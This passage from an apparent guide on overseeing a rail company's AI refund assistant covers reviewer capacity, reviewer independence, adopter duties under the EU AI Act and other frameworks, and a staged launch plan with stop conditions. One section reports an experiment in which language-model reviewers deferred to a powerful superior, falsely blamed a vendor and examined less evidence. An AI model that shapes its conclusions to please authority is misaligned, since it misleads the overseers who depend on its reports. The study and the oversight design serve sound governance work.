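A clerk can properly review about 120 refusals in a six-hour day. If the assistant refuses more claims than that, the company has to hire more reviewers or choose which refusals to check. It could review every refusal of a late claim or a claim from a passenger with booked assistance, plus a random sample of the rest. The software should record the others as unreviewed. If it marks them as approved, managers will think that someone has checked them.

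#### Reviewers outside the project

Ma and colleagues tested how authority affects review, again with language models instead of people. The simulated reviewers had to find the cause of an incident that someone had wrongly blamed on a vendor. The real cause was internal. The reviewers' public conclusions blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the claim came from an intern, and in 20.0% when the same claim came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. They also opened fewer of the evidence records when the claim came from the vice-president.

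A smaller experiment with 48 runs was designed to separate the effect of the title from the effect of power over the reviewer. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, though with so few runs this could be chance (p = 0.07). The title alone didn't raise it. When an independent check of the evidence was added before the conclusion became official, none of 20 new runs, all with one model, ended in a false accusation of the vendor.

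These percentages should not be applied to clerks, but a clerk whose next promotion depends on the head of customer service has a stronger reason to defer than a simulated reviewer does. The person who reviews refusals should therefore report to someone else, perhaps the complaints manager. The internal auditor can check both of them by re-examining a few decisions.

An outside reviewer is more independent but may know less about refunds than the staff who handle them. Pairing an auditor who has no stake in the launch with an experienced clerk partly solves this, because the clerk can recognise an error and the auditor can insist that somebody fix it.

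### What laws and standards require of adopters

Most AI rules apply mainly to developers, but several also cover organisations that use AI systems. It helps to ask whether the rail company could fulfil each duty while the disability exception was still missing.

#### The EU AI Act

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer", and its heaviest duties apply to deployers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't plan on another extension.

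Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, credit decisions, insurance, education and critical infrastructure. An assistant that handles rail refunds almost certainly falls outside it, but the high-risk duties could apply if the rail company used a similar model to screen job applicants. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

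Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties.

- The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions, as the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* states. This could expose a use that the vendor never intended, but not a mistake in the company's own refund rules.
- It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", in the Act's words as copied in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. An experienced clerk who can overrule the system would meet this standard and could find a missing exception. The Act also requires "necessary support", which should include enough time.
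- Where it controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Checking this could reveal an outdated policy page.
- It must monitor the system, inform others of a risk and suspend use where necessary, duties that Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises. Monitoring would help only if it covered the exceptions.
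- An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Staff who learn of the system early may object to a bad assumption, as the staff at Commonwealth Bank did, but that part of the Article doesn't require the employer to ask them.

Some lighter duties already apply to the refund assistant if the company offers it to passengers in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company can count as a provider for this purpose if it puts its own brand on a chatbot. Text the assistant generates also needs a machine-readable mark, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026.

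Providers and deployers must also support AI literacy among their staff. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the amended law doesn't require any particular level of literacy, so in practice companies will document their training programmes. A company could meet all these current duties and still refuse every late claim from a disabled passenger.

#### US, international and Singaporean guidance

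The US Office of Management and Budget has issued three memoranda on AI that bind federal agencies but not private rail companies. M-25-21, from April 2025, covers the use of AI. For high-impact uses, it requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with an independent review, continued monitoring, trained human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies have to stop using systems that don't comply unless an official grants a waiver. M-25-22, from the same month, covers purchasing and includes contract terms on testing, monitoring and notice of new AI features. M-26-04, from December 2025, sets out what information agencies should get from language model vendors, such as model cards and acceptable-use policies.

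NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) covers most of the practices in this section. It recommends gathering requirements from the relevant people, involving assessors who didn't build the system, and deciding explicitly whether development or deployment should proceed. It also recommends assigning responsibility for switching off a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use.

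ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires impact assessments, internal audits and corrective action. Companies can get certified against it, but the certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy of a particular product. The rail company could therefore earn one without anyone asking a clerk about line closures.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, is also voluntary and is the most specific of these about systems that can act. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access, require human approval at important points, and check whether human oversight still works over time. The last recommendation resembles the argument for seeded errors.

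| Rule or guidance | Could expose a misspecification | Mostly records a process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU duties for high-risk deployers | Competent overseers, suitable data, monitoring | Notices to workers, registration by public bodies, keeping logs |
| EU duties that already apply to the chatbot | Little | Telling users that it is AI, documenting staff training |
| US federal memoranda | Testing, independent review, appeals | Lists of AI uses, collecting vendor documents |
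| NIST framework | Gathering requirements, outside assessors | Written policies and roles |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Impact assessment, internal audit, corrective action | Policy documents, the certificate |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Access limits, approval points, checks on oversight | Allocating responsibilities |

The duties in the middle column require someone to compare the system with information from outside its specification, such as a clerk's experience or a passenger's appeal. Even these duties can become formalities, as when an independent reviewer reads only the manual and so misses the same exception the developer missed.

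### A plan for the refund assistant

The rail company could fit its plan on one page. The person responsible signs at each step, and the internal auditor can reopen any decision.

| Step | Document | Check | Person responsible | Stop if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aims | Requirements record and list of unacceptable outcomes | Two experienced clerks and a disability charity look for missing rules | Head of customer service | A known exception has no entry, or closure rate has no error measure beside it |
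| Vendor | Contract and trial results | The company runs its own claims through the whole product | Lawyer | The vendor won't give notice of changes or provide records |
| Instructions | Prompt with each line linked to the record | A clerk compares the prompt with recent claims | Developer | A rule has no owner, or two rules conflict |
| Data and tools | List of current documents and permitted actions | Staff ask questions with known answers and try every way to exceed £50 | Finance director | The assistant uses a retired page, or one customer can get more than £50 |
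| Launch | Results for 100 unseen exceptions | Two clerks agree on the answers before the test | Internal auditor | More than five are wrong, or any result is on the unacceptable list |
| Live service | Incident log and weekly review | A clerk outside the project reads 25 exceptions and receives seeded errors | Complaints manager | Five or more of the 25 are wrong; exceptions then go to staff |

A board member should check the internal auditor's decision to launch, since she can't reopen it herself. He could do this without repeating the tests, by reading the wrong answers and asking one clerk whether anything is missing.

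### If the organisation can afford only three checks

A small organisation should keep the checks that find different kinds of error.

1. *Have an experienced member of staff read the rules before launch.* She should see the prompt, the policy documents and the list of unacceptable outcomes, and compare them with recent difficult cases. This takes an afternoon and is the best chance of finding a requirement that nobody wrote down.

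2. *Test the exceptions before launch and after every change.* Checking 100 answers at three minutes each takes five hours, plus the time to agree on the right answers. This catches a model that ignores a clear rule, and it can also catch an update that breaks something.

3. *Have someone outside the project review live exceptions every week, with the power to stop the assistant.* Reading 25 takes 75 minutes. She should choose them from the organisation's own records and complaints, not from the assistant's labels. Unlike the other two, this check can catch a problem that arises without any change the organisation knows about, such as an unannounced update by the vendor.

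The third check is easier for smaller organisations. With 1,000 conversations a month and the same share of exceptions, an organisation would have about 20 exceptions, which one person could read in an hour.

The organisation should also keep the spending cap in the software, since it costs almost nothing to run, although it limits losses rather than catching errors. Certification and a separate audit team can wait. If the organisation cannot keep the tests, the clerk's reading and the weekly review all in full, it should probably shorten the tests first, because a test set written without the clerk would omit the same exceptions as the prompt.
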